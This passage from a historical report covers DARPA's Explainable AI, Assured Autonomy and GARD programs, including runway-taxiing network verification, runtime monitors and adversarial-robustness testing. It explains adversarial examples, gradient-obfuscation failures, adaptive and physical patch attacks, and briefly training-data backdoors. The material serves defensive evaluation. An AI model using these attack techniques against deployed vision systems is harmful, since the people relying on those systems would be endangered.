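Berkouk and colleagues think the separate causes all came from outside AI research. The military wanted systems it could trust, regulators wanted compliance, and the public wanted fairness. In their view, explainable AI is a "frontier space" between AI developers and everyone else. It absorbs criticism and supplies tools, however imperfect, that reassure people while developers keep improving their models. They stress that nobody planned this and that individual researchers do not intend it.

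They support the argument with figures showing that the people who build the leading models are mostly not the people who explain them. Nearly 60% of the 100 most cited authors in explainable AI had published nothing on deep learning before they entered the field. Only 10 of the 100 most cited authors in AI appear in the French collection, and only one helped write any of the collection's 100 most cited papers.

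Their other main evidence is the number of literature reviews. Reviews make up at least five times as large a share of papers in explainable AI as in comparable computer science topics. They suspect that these reviews, which propose competing ways of classifying the methods, mainly serve outsiders who need an overview. They also note that theorists have proved some popular methods can be no better than random guessing at certain tasks, and that this has done little to change practice. In fairness research, by contrast, proofs that several definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once changed the questions researchers asked.

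Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. This imbalance illustrates the field's disorder and is consistent with pressure to supply solutions.

The figures on authors are less convincing because they lack a comparison. Deep learning was young in 2016, and most computer scientists had published nothing on it. Explaining models to people also requires psychologists and designers, whom DARPA recruited. Leading researchers in any large science tend to specialize, and the same test might make computer security or database research look like a shield too. The figures on reviews do include a comparison, but there are more ordinary explanations for them. The subject is new, spread over many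 disciplines, and popular in medicine, where reviews are a standard type of publication.

Even if every demand for explanations came from outside, that would not show that meeting those demands protects AI from criticism. Showing that would require cases in which a regulator or the public dropped an objection because a developer supplied an explanation, and the French article describes none. The article leaves room for this doubt by discussing what would follow if the protective function "were confirmed". Explanations can also give critics material, for example by revealing that a medical model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. In the Moshkovitz survey, 18 of the 34 people used explanations to find faults in their own models, which does little to protect AI from criticism.

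### The name, the volume and the content

DARPA probably deserves most of the credit for the name "explainable AI". A few papers had used it before 2016, but it spread only after DARPA announced its program, and later researchers trace it to the agency. Cappuccio and colleagues, for example, write that DARPA "initially formalised" the field in 2017. The debate over a right to explanation and the full names of LIME and SHAP also spread forms of the word "explain", so a similar term might have caught on anyway, but the exact phrase and its abbreviation are hard to account for without the program. Surveys then helped establish them. Three of the ten most cited papers in Shrinivasa's list are surveys with "explainable AI" or "explainable artificial intelligence" in their titles.

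Most of the increase in publications would probably have happened without DARPA. It most likely began because opaque models were in practical use, and most likely continued and spread to other disciplines because free tools were available. European law and concern about fairness added to the demand. DARPA's announcement of its program may have brought the surge forward somewhat by showing researchers that the subject was now respectable and fundable, but that effect can't be separated from the others using publication counts.

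The program had the least influence on the content of the research. DARPA wanted explanations that help end users make decisions, but only 11% of the 617 conference papers included a study with users. The most common topics were concept-based explanations (31%) and mechanistic interpretability (19%), the attempt to work out the computations inside a network. One DARPA team had worked on concepts, but much of this research is for people who study or build models.

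Funding acknowledgements in papers from 2017 to 2021 would show how much work the program paid for. To measure relabelling, someone could check whether individual researchers changed their methods after August 2016 or only their abstracts. The most valuable evidence is the list, in DARPA's files, of groups that applied and lost. If groups that narrowly missed a contract later published as much on explainable AI as groups that narrowly won one, the money made little difference to their output. Comparing these groups with similar ones that never applied would then give some idea of the effect of the announcement itself.

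## Assured Autonomy and the spread of its name

An explanation can help a person decide whether to rely on a system, but a driverless vehicle often has to act before anyone could read one. In August 2017, a year after announcing Explainable AI, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a program for such vehicles. It was meant to produce evidence that a vehicle controlled partly by a neural network is safe, both before it sets out and while it is moving. A university institute and a conference now use the name, but most researchers who try to prove properties of neural networks call their work something else.

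### The problem the program set

Makers of aircraft and other dangerous machines usually show that their software is safe by following a strict development process and then testing the product. When DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, the program's manager, Sandeep Neema, objected that this approach assumes a system will not learn or change after deployment. The standards behind the approach were also meant mainly for machines with a human operator.

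The aviation software standard DO-178C shows the difficulty. Developers have to demonstrate that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. With ordinary code, they can trace each part to a requirement and check that their tests have exercised it. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, pointed out that developers cannot do this for a neural network, because nothing in its source code corresponds to a requirement. (Darren Cofer worked at Collins Aerospace, which had a team in the program.)

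DARPA used the term "learning-enabled component" for a part whose behavior comes from a learning process. In *Assured Autonomy*, slides for the Proposers Day, Neema (2017) compared two electronic braking systems. Engineers could assure the one that obeys a driver's pedal, but not the one that brakes by itself when a trained network spots an obstacle. Even a network that has stopped learning will encounter weather, lighting and obstacles that were missing from its training data. Testing until nothing new turns up is impractical. Neema cited an estimate from the research organization RAND that testing a self-driving car on the road would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

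DARPA hoped to extend formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a stated property. It had recently used them on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program. According to DARPA (2025), researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code on a hobbyist's quadcopter, and the program later protected a Boeing helicopter, the Little Bird. Hired attackers had taken over the original systems remotely. At the end of the program, they tried again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board, but failed.

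*Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) lists Rockwell Collins, Boeing, Galois, HRL Laboratories and the University of Minnesota among the members of the team behind this work. All five later worked on Assured Autonomy, Rockwell Collins as part of Collins Aerospace. But their earlier proofs covered code that people had written for a known purpose. A proof needs an exact statement of what the software should do, and nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are a runway.

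### How continual assurance works

DARPA's official program page, *Assured Autonomy*, calls the goal "continual assurance". Engineers make a provisional case for safety at design time, then keep checking and updating it while the vehicle operates.

The work at design time includes proving properties of the network within stated limits. Such a property has this form:

for every input x in a set X, the network's output N(x) is in a set Y

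An invented network with one input shows how a proof can go. Suppose x is an aircraft's distance from the centerline, in some unit, and y is the size of the steering correction:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 while x is between −1 and 1. The quick method puts limits on the two parts, a and b, separately. Each can be as large as 1, so y might reach 2, and the proof fails. But a and b are never positive at the same time. If the engineer splits the problem into negative and positive values of x, either a or b is zero in each half, so y is at most 1 and the property holds. Verification programs do the same for networks with thousands of such parts. In the worst case, each part doubles the number of cases, which is why large networks are so hard to verify.

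The proof covers only inputs between −1 and 1. Neema's slides therefore call results of this kind "conditional evidence", and the vehicle needs a monitor to check that the condition still holds. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes monitors that use a statistical method called inductive conformal prediction. Engineers set aside some normal examples and score how unusual each one is. If, say, only three in 1,000 were as unusual as the latest camera image, the monitor would warn that the network may be unreliable. Missing such images is dangerous, but too many false alarms would keep stopping the vehicle.

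After a warning, the vehicle switches to a safe fallback, such as a simpler controller or a halt. This helps only if engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback more easily than the network. Cofer's slides list that as an open question.

The last element is the assurance case, the structured argument that the system is safe. Its main claim might be that the aircraft will stay on the runway, supported by a claim that the network's position estimates are accurate. If a monitor reports an unfamiliar image, the second claim no longer holds, and the argument has to rely on the fallback instead. DARPA wanted software that would re-evaluate the argument while the system was running.

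Neema's slides gave these targets:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables describing the system's state | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing load from monitoring | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 before | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

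Neema labeled the figures as illustrations and told proposers to develop measures suited to their own methods. The program therefore had no common measure like the word error rate, which let anyone compare two speech recognizers. Its testing was partly independent, because a group that supplied a test vehicle could not also be paid to develop assurance methods.

### The taxiing aircraft

The program's best-documented test case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centerline of a runway. A camera on the right wing takes pictures, and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its nose points away from it. An ordinary controller then turns the two estimates into a steering angle. One version used this formula, with p for the distance in meters and θ for the heading error in degrees:

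steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

For an aircraft 5 meters off the line and pointing 10 degrees further away from it, the steering angle is −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees, which turns it back toward the line. If the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight, the steering angle is zero and the aircraft keeps drifting away.

Boeing required TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at Berkeley tested this in a flight simulator. Boeing did not tell the testers which images the network had learned from, so they did not know where its gaps might be. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position over more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 meters off the line,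 they relaxed the requirement to getting within 1.5 meters in the first ten seconds and then staying there.

TaxiNet met this requirement in 55% of runs and left the runway in 9%. It did badly in dim early-morning light and veered off where another runway crossed its own. It was also erratic on clear afternoons. The testers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon, and when they turned shadows off in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared. They then repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network, not the controller.

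Retraining on a wider range of simulated images raised the success rate to about 83% and cut departures from the runway to 0.6%, though the system still had trouble at the intersection. The starting positions were harsher than in normal use, but a system that fails one run in six is far from ready for an airport. The experiment was useful because it found failures that could easily happen in real life, and their causes, but it could not prove that no others remained.

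The Collins team dealt with the remaining failures at run time. Three monitors could estimate the aircraft's position without the network. The system preferred the one that used GPS, then the one that detected the centerline with conventional image processing, and finally the one that used motion sensors. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data. If the aircraft seemed likely to stray too far, the system ordered it to slow down or halt. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided some unnecessary stops. The team used formal methods to generate the software that chose between monitors and issued the orders, and to prove that this software was correct.

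To test the design, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but does not say how many trials the team ran. The proof covered the switching software but not the network, for which Cofer said engineers could not yet rely on formal methods. If GPS and conventional image processing are good enough to catch the network's mistakes, they may also be good enough to steer the aircraft, in which case the network is worth having only if it usually performs better.

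A group at Stanford went further and proved something about the network itself. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, got around the problem of defining a runway in pixels as follows:

1. They trained a second network on 10,000 simulator images to draw the runway as seen from any given position and heading. Two further inputs allowed for variation, such as how much of a centerline dash was visible.
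2. They connected it to the steering network. The combined network took four numbers as input instead of an image.
3. They divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the smallest and largest steering angle possible in each.
4. From those angles, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated the calculation until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

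They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error under 10 degrees, would be near the center within 16 seconds and stay there. But the guarantee applies only to images that the second network can draw, which came from one 200-meter stretch of one runway. The proof also depended on simplifications, which *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists. It used gray images of 8 by 16 pixels (128 numbers) in place of the original color images of 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 numbers).

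Small changes outside those limits can matter. *SAVER* (2024) reports a test in which random noise corrupted the small images and the aircraft started 5 meters off the line. After 100 meters of taxiing, it could not achieve 90% reliability in getting within 1 meter of the line. The Stanford proof did not cover noisy images, so the two results are consistent, but a real camera will sometimes produce such images.

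### Results in the air, on land and undersea

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the demonstrations on three kinds of vehicle that ended the first phase. For the air demonstration, Boeing used a small test aircraft taxiing on the ground. The assurance software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the camera picture was noisy or blocked, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

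HRL Laboratories and an Army research center used a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. Its learned component sorted laser measurements into ground and not ground so the vehicle could find obstacles. HRL had proved some mathematical properties of the method, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle's behavior departed from the mathematical model. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. It needed only basic guidance, and it combined several missions into one.

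These demonstrations show that the parts could work together on real machines. They are much weaker evidence of how safe the machines were, because DARPA's account gives no failure rates and no figures for any of Neema's targets. Neema said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technologies, including covering more hazards and coping with changes in the environment.

The Collins team next worked on avoiding other aircraft in flight. Halting had worked well on the runway but was no help with this problem. The team's design paired the network with a conventional avoidance function. Proofs were the hardest part to scale up. The version of the taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) had about 100 layers and over two million adjustable parameters, far more than the simplified system in the Stanford proof.

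DARPA planned to end the program in the spring of 2022. That May, *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, named William Martin as the program's lead. Neema had handed over the program before it ended, as Gunning had with Explainable AI.

### Who else uses the name

The phrase "assured autonomy" was in use before DARPA's program. By 2015, NASA's plan for aeronautics research had "Assured Autonomy for Aviation Transformation" as one of its main themes. Some of the program's methods were older too. Cofer's slides cite a 2013 Air Force report on run-time assurance, the practice of pairing a complex controller with a monitor and a safe backup. Xenofon Koutsoukos, who co-wrote that report, later helped lead Vanderbilt's team in the program, so DARPA was again paying people who had already started on the problem.

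The largest organization with the name is the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, run by the university's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and its engineering school. The university committed $30 million to establish it in 2020, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins researchers advance AI and autonomous machines* (2021). LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021), in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, define its work as making autonomous technology reliable, improving how it interacts with its surroundings, and earning trust through policy and governance. Only the first of these aims closely matches DARPA's program. The institute's early projects included work on privacy and fairness, and a policy framework for self-driving cars.

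DARPA did not name Johns Hopkins in its account of the demonstrations, though the two groups knew each other. 2event's listing for *The Future of Humans and Machines* includes both Neema and the institute's co-director, Cara LaPointe, as speakers. The institute later led the university's part in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the Department of Commerce set up to develop safety standards. Posts by the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy show that it was still publicizing its researchers' work in November 2025.

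The Computing Community Consortium, which advises on research priorities and is funded by the National Science Foundation, held three workshops on assured autonomy between October 2019 and July 2020. Ufuk Topcu and six co-organizers reported the results in *Assured Autonomy* in October 2020. According to Topcu's slides, two federal working groups had requested the series, so government interest extended beyond DARPA. CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #1* lists ethics, regulation and privacy among the first workshop's topics, and medicine among its applications. The University of Texas at Austin, where Topcu worked, was also a partner in one DARPA team, but the workshops did not adopt DARPA's narrower definition. They were a one-time effort that ended with the report.

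The assured autonomy conference has the closest ties to the DARPA program. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a website for the program's software, advertised it. It first met online in March 2022 as an IEEE conference, with a chair from Johns Hopkins APL. The third conference, at Vanderbilt in October 2024, was small, with 124 pages of proceedings, and there is no sign of another since.

In 2026 the words still appear in event titles, such as *ICDSAAS-26*, a May workshop at CPS-IoT Week on "safe and assured autonomous systems". People DARPA did not fund therefore use the phrase, but this is only weak evidence that DARPA spread it. Others had used it before, "assured" and "autonomy" are ordinary words in this area, and Johns Hopkins and the workshop organizers gave it a much broader meaning than DARPA had.

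### What verification researchers call their work

Researchers who verify neural networks rarely call their field assured autonomy. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) lists "formal verification", "formal methods" and "certified robustness" among its keywords, but not "assured autonomy". Even work that started in the program has taken other names. *Towards Verified AI-Based Autonomy*, a 2026 NETYS keynote on tools that the Berkeley team used for TaxiNet, calls the subject "Verified AI".

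Other DARPA terms spread further. In a keynote at a NASA symposium, *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu (2024) used "learning-enabled", the program's term for systems with trained parts. TaxiNet, which Boeing built for the program, became a standard example. The Stanford group worked on it with money from NASA and the National Science Foundation, and the problem reappears in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) and *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). This reuse is good evidence that DARPA gave the wider subject a problem to work on.

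The verification competition, VNN-COMP, has done more to unite the field than the program has. Researchers founded it in 2020 because there were so many verification tools that users could not tell which to choose. Eight teams took part that year, using their own computers, and there was no winner. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter contest with 13 tools. The organizers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each tool gets a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or produce an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because a false proof of safety is worse than no proof.

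This competition has shared problems and file formats and a fixed score, which makes it much closer to the common task method than anything in Assured Autonomy. It lacks a neutral tester, because several organizers come from groups that also enter tools. Public benchmarks, results and scoring scripts partly make up for this.

The results show how much verification has improved. One benchmark uses 45 small networks that advise pilots on how to avoid collisions. Early attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows just under two minutes for each property. The best tools put limits on a network's outputs and split the problem when the limits are too loose, as in the invented steering example. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was "vibe-coded", meaning its developers had AI write the code.

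Large image networks remain difficult to verify. Ladner and colleagues include networks that sort small color photographs into ten classes and were trained to be easy to verify. One classifies 57% of the photographs correctly, but a leading tool could prove for only 35% of all the photographs that the answer was right and would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 3% of its range. The tools also make mistakes. The winner of the main contest gave one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. An assurance case that relies on a verifier therefore also needs evidence about the verifier.

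Some of the competition's people and money came from the DARPA program. Taylor Johnson, one of the leaders of Vanderbilt's team, has co-written the competition's reports for years, and Vanderbilt entered two tools in 2026. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark based on predicting when aircraft parts will wear out. Brix and colleagues acknowledge an Assured Autonomy contract among several sources of funding. By 2026 the acknowledgments listed a later DARPA program, along with the Air Force, the National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation. Two companies paid for the computing.

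The competition would probably exist without Assured Autonomy. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had published Reluplex, an influential method for verifying the collision-avoidance networks, before DARPA announced the program. The winning tool comes mainly from universities that DARPA did not name in its account of the demonstrations, and a laboratory at ETH Zurich paid for the competition's computing in 2022. DARPA's money most likely helped some groups move faster and gave them aircraft, trucks and submarines to work on. The competition, which runs software tools on rented computers, does not provide such vehicles, and few verification groups could have arranged access to them on their own.

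## Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, and how defenses are tested

Verification tools are meant to prove that no small change to an image can alter a network's answer. For most networks such changes exist, and an attacker can search for them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a visually altered stop sign that a person would still recognize, but that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit.

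DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) on its official program page, *GARD*. The field already existed, and the page describes it as "a rapidly proliferating field of research" in which people had proposed dozens of attacks and defenses. DARPA hoped to add theory, more realistic threats and better tests. The tests mattered most, because developers kept publishing defenses that failed as soon as somebody else attacked them properly.

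### How defenses fooled their developers

To test a defense, researchers first decide how much an attacker may change. A common rule for images allows each color value to move by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%, which people hardly notice. For an image x with the correct label y, an adversarial example is then an image x′ such that:

every value in x′ is within 8/255 of the same value in x, and the model's answer for x′ is not y

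The usual search for x′ uses the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. An attack program follows the gradient in many small steps. The model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still gets right after the attack. That figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack might find examples that this one missed.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless, which kept the standard attack from finding adversarial examples that still existed.

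Here is an invented example of how this can mislead a developer. Suppose a model scores each picture and calls it a stop sign if the score is above zero. Ten pictures of stop signs have the whole numbers from 1 to 10 as their scores. An attacker's permitted changes can lower any score by at most 6.5.

- **Clean pictures:** The model gets all ten right, so its accuracy is 100%.
- **A fixed attack:** The developer adds a step that rounds off the colors. The score now moves in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A standard attack has nothing to follow and lowers each score by only 1.5. One picture fails, and accuracy is 90%.
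- **An adaptive attack:** An attacker who knows about the rounding estimates the gradient another way and lowers each score by the full 6.5. Six pictures fail, and accuracy is 40%.

Without the rounding, the standard attack would have lowered each score by 6.5, and accuracy would also have been 40%. The defense therefore added no robustness, but its developer could have reported 90% accuracy in good faith.

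Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each of the seven defenses and defeated six completely and one partly. Four of the seven got no images right under attack, two got 5% and 9%, and the last kept 55%. The other two of the nine did not hide the gradient. Both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it learns and teach it the right answers. In the version by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, training looks for the model weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

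average over the training images of [the largest error that any allowed change can cause]

That model still got 47% of images right under attack. It became the standard that later defenses had to beat.

Security researchers already had a reason to expect this outcome. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how a system works, so a defense has to work even when it isn't secret. An attack taken from an earlier paper is a much weaker test. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that there are none.

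### What DARPA asked for

DARPA published the BAA, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, on February 12, 2019. It describes an arms race that the attackers were winning and a field that "now appears increasingly pessimistic". That same month, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), who were outside the program, also wrote that few defenses had succeeded against adaptive attacks. Their paper, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, offered the community a shared guide to testing defenses.

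DARPA's manager for the program, Hava Siegelmann, wanted defenses that would work against broad classes of attack, and suggested the immune system as a model. The BAA planned 48 months of work from December 2019 and divided it as follows:

- **Theory:** Teams would look for the causes of vulnerability and for limits on what a defense can achieve.
- **Defenses:** Teams would build defenses for still images and for either audio or video. DARPA called this "the heart of the GARD program".
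- **Evaluation:** One team would build a test bed and supply the attacks.

No organization could work on both defenses and the test bed, and a separate government evaluator would design the scenarios. This arrangement was closer to the neutral testing of the speech programs than anything in Explainable AI had been. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world, for example with stickers on a road sign. Most researchers at the time altered digital images directly, which assumes that the attacker has already gained access to the system. DARPA also included attacks on training data, including hidden backdoors, which were the whole subject of IARPA's TrojAI.

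DARPA defined two main measures, using four accuracy figures:

- N = accuracy with no attack and no defense
- P = accuracy under attack with no defense
- B = accuracy under attack with an existing defense, such as Mądry's
- M = accuracy under attack with the new defense

The "defense figure of merit" is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

The "defense improvement over baseline defense" compares that recovery with what an existing defense achieves:

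DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

For images, the goals rose from a DFOM of 0.3 and a DIBD of 1.3 in the first phase to a DFOM of 0.95 and a DIBD of 3 in the last. For sound and video, the final DIBD goal was 100. A new defense can reach 100 only if the existing one recovers at most one percentage point of accuracy, so DARPA evidently expected existing defenses to be almost useless for sound and video.

Both measures depend on how strong the attack is, since a weak attack makes any defense look good. DARPA warned in the BAA that people could game a related measure by pairing a weak attack with a weak defense. But it also barred the teams from developing new attacks, so they had to rely on published ones, which the test bed's developers could adapt to each scenario.

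That restriction was probably a less serious flaw in practice than it looks. A proper test needs an attack designed for the defense in question, but such an attack can be built from known techniques. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later broke 13 defenses using only well-known techniques, which they chose and combined to suit each one. An evaluator with enough time and skill could do the same under DARPA's rule.

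### The test bed and the teaching material

DARPA released GARD's main tools to the public in December 2021, when Bruce Draper was managing the program (DARPA, 2021). Two Six Technologies built Armory, the test bed. A user writes a file that names a model, dataset, attack and defense, and Armory runs the combination in a standard software environment. Other laboratories can repeat the run exactly or swap in a different defense.

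Armory takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM started outside the program. Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD "made it better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). That fairly describes DARPA's part, since the library was already in use and now belongs to an open-source foundation.

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, contributed a dataset called APRICOT. According to Armory's *Scenarios*, it has more than 1,000 photographs of ordinary places containing printed patches that can make software detect objects that are not there. The photographs capture real lighting and camera angles, but the patches cannot be changed once photographed, so APRICOT can only supply a fixed attack.

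A later version, DAPRICOT, dealt with this problem. Photographers put green screens where the patches would go and recorded the lighting. An evaluator can then insert a patch designed for a particular defense and render it as if someone had printed it and put it there. *REAP* (2023), another patch benchmark, also used realistic images and let the attack adjust to the model. Realistic physical tests therefore became a shared interest, though groups other than GARD could also have thought of them.

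Google Research contributed a set of broken defenses, which DARPA called "test dummies". Each one uses a common defense idea and has a known flaw. Students learn to question their own work by trying to find the flaw. DARPA had seen developers assume that a defense would work broadly, then find that it failed after a minor change to the attack. The exercise addresses this by letting students practice adaptive testing, which people learn mostly by doing.

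### What the tests found

Armory's documentation gives results for standard models with and without simple defenses, such as saving an image in a compressed format to wipe out small changes. Armory reports these figures for a classifier of satellite images and one that recognizes actions in video:

| Task and attack | Clean accuracy | Under attack, no defense | Under attack, simple defense |
|---|---|---|---|
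| Satellite images, faint pattern over the whole image | 93% | 6% | 40% |
| Satellite images, visible patch | 93% | 23% | 21% |
| Video, small changes at the most influential points | 92% | 0% | 81% |
| Video, altered border around the picture | 92% | 0% | 3% |

Compression worked well against one video attack and hardly at all against another, so a developer who tested only one of them could conclude either that compression works or that it doesn't. In speech recognition, compression raised the word error rate from 10% to 13% on clean recordings and from 46% to 53% under one attack.

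The first row of the table also shows how a fixed attack inflates DARPA's own measure:

DFOM = (40 − 6) / (93 − 6) = 0.39

Ordinary image compression would therefore have met the first-phase goal of 0.3. But the testers had designed the altered images to fool the undefended model, without accounting for compression, and then shown the same images to the defended one. The DFOM against the patch was slightly below zero.

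Attacks that imitate physical objects were harder to stop. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger of two patch attacks succeeded 99% of the time whether or not the images were compressed. The weaker one succeeded 56% of the time without compression and 61% with it. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports tests of object detectors on simulated street scenes. In overhead views, a patch cut the share of objects that a camera-based detector found from 55% to 19%, and raised the number of nonexistent objects it reported from fewer than 4 per image to about 54. That test used only 15 images, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

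Adding a second sensor helped somewhat. In the street-level scenes, a detector that used both a camera and a depth sensor scored 0.90 out of 1 on clean images and 0.50 with the patch, which compression raised to 0.57. The camera alone went from 0.79 to 0.38. An attacker who can disturb both sensors can therefore still greatly reduce the detector's score.

These tables measure how hard the scenarios were, not how good the defenses were that DARPA paid teams to invent. Those teams included one from Intel and Georgia Tech, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*. Matt Turek, who had earlier managed Explainable AI and was by then a deputy office director, said in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses". DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported the remark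 without giving accuracy figures.

Turek also said that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which can adapt them for military use. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, lists the same tools. GARD therefore had a recipient for its work, which many research programs lack. The transfer is evidence that an office accepted the tools, but little evidence of how often anyone there runs them. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in 2025 because the program was ending.

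### Adaptive testing becomes normal and still falls short

Adaptive testing spread quickly, and mostly before GARD could have had any effect, since the program was planned to start in December 2019. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no developers tested their defenses this way in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defenses from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though nearly all had been published with some adaptive test. They offered to show the developers their attacks before publication. All but one group replied, and every group that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

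Often the developers had borrowed an attack that was adapted to an earlier defense and did not suit their own. Others had attacked every part of a complicated defense at once when attacking one weak part would have been enough. Several had combined a new idea with adversarial training and produced a model less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues published five warning signs that a defense might be hiding its gradient. One is that an attack gets no better when it is allowed larger changes, which suggests that the attack is failing for technical reasons. They cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had also begun to treat these signs as a sufficient test, even though a defense could show none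 of them and still be hiding its gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own analysis. This makes defenses hard to rank. If each research group designs the attack on its own defense, a high score may only mean that the attack was weak.

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein offered a partial solution called AutoAttack. It runs four different attacks without requiring the user to choose their settings, and it counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. One of the attacks does not use gradients, so hiding the gradient won't stop it. AutoAttack cannot tailor its attacks to the weak point of a particular defense, but it gives developers a minimum test that they cannot easily weaken by accident.

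The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, an automatic test, to rank models on small color photographs. It also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained with any attack, including attacks designed for a particular defense, and flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

A model called k-Winners-Take-All shows why both are useful. Its developers replaced a standard part of the network with one that makes the output jump when the input changes slightly. Out of every 10,000 images, the figures on RobustBench imply that it gets:

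- 7,928 right when nobody attacks it
- 1,850 right under AutoAttack
- 740 right under a stronger attack that somebody ran on it separately

Such large corrections are rare on the leaderboard. Of the 98 defended models listed in April 2026, only four had a best-known result more than one percentage point below AutoAttack's. AutoAttack may approximate true robustness well for the models that people submit, most of which rely on adversarial training. The small gaps don't prove this, however, because few people may have tried hard to break the other 94 models.

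Progress on this one problem has been real but slow. Mądry's model from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44% on RobustBench, and the best model has 74%. The same model gets 94% of clean images right. DARPA's measures put that in perspective. An ordinary model on the leaderboard gets 94.8% of clean images right and none under attack, so with Mądry's model as the existing defense, the best entry has:

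DFOM = (73.7 − 0) / (94.8 − 0) = 0.78

DIBD = (73.7 − 0) / (44.0 − 0) = 1.7

It would meet GARD's second-phase goal for the first measure but miss the goal of 2 for the second. Even a perfect defense could not reach the final goal of 3 on that measure, because 3 × 44% is more than 100%. GARD intended to use larger and harder image sets, where the existing defense would leave more room for improvement. Still, the comparison suggests that DARPA based its goals on ambition rather than on a forecast of what four years of work could achieve.

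### Who paid, and which tools people used

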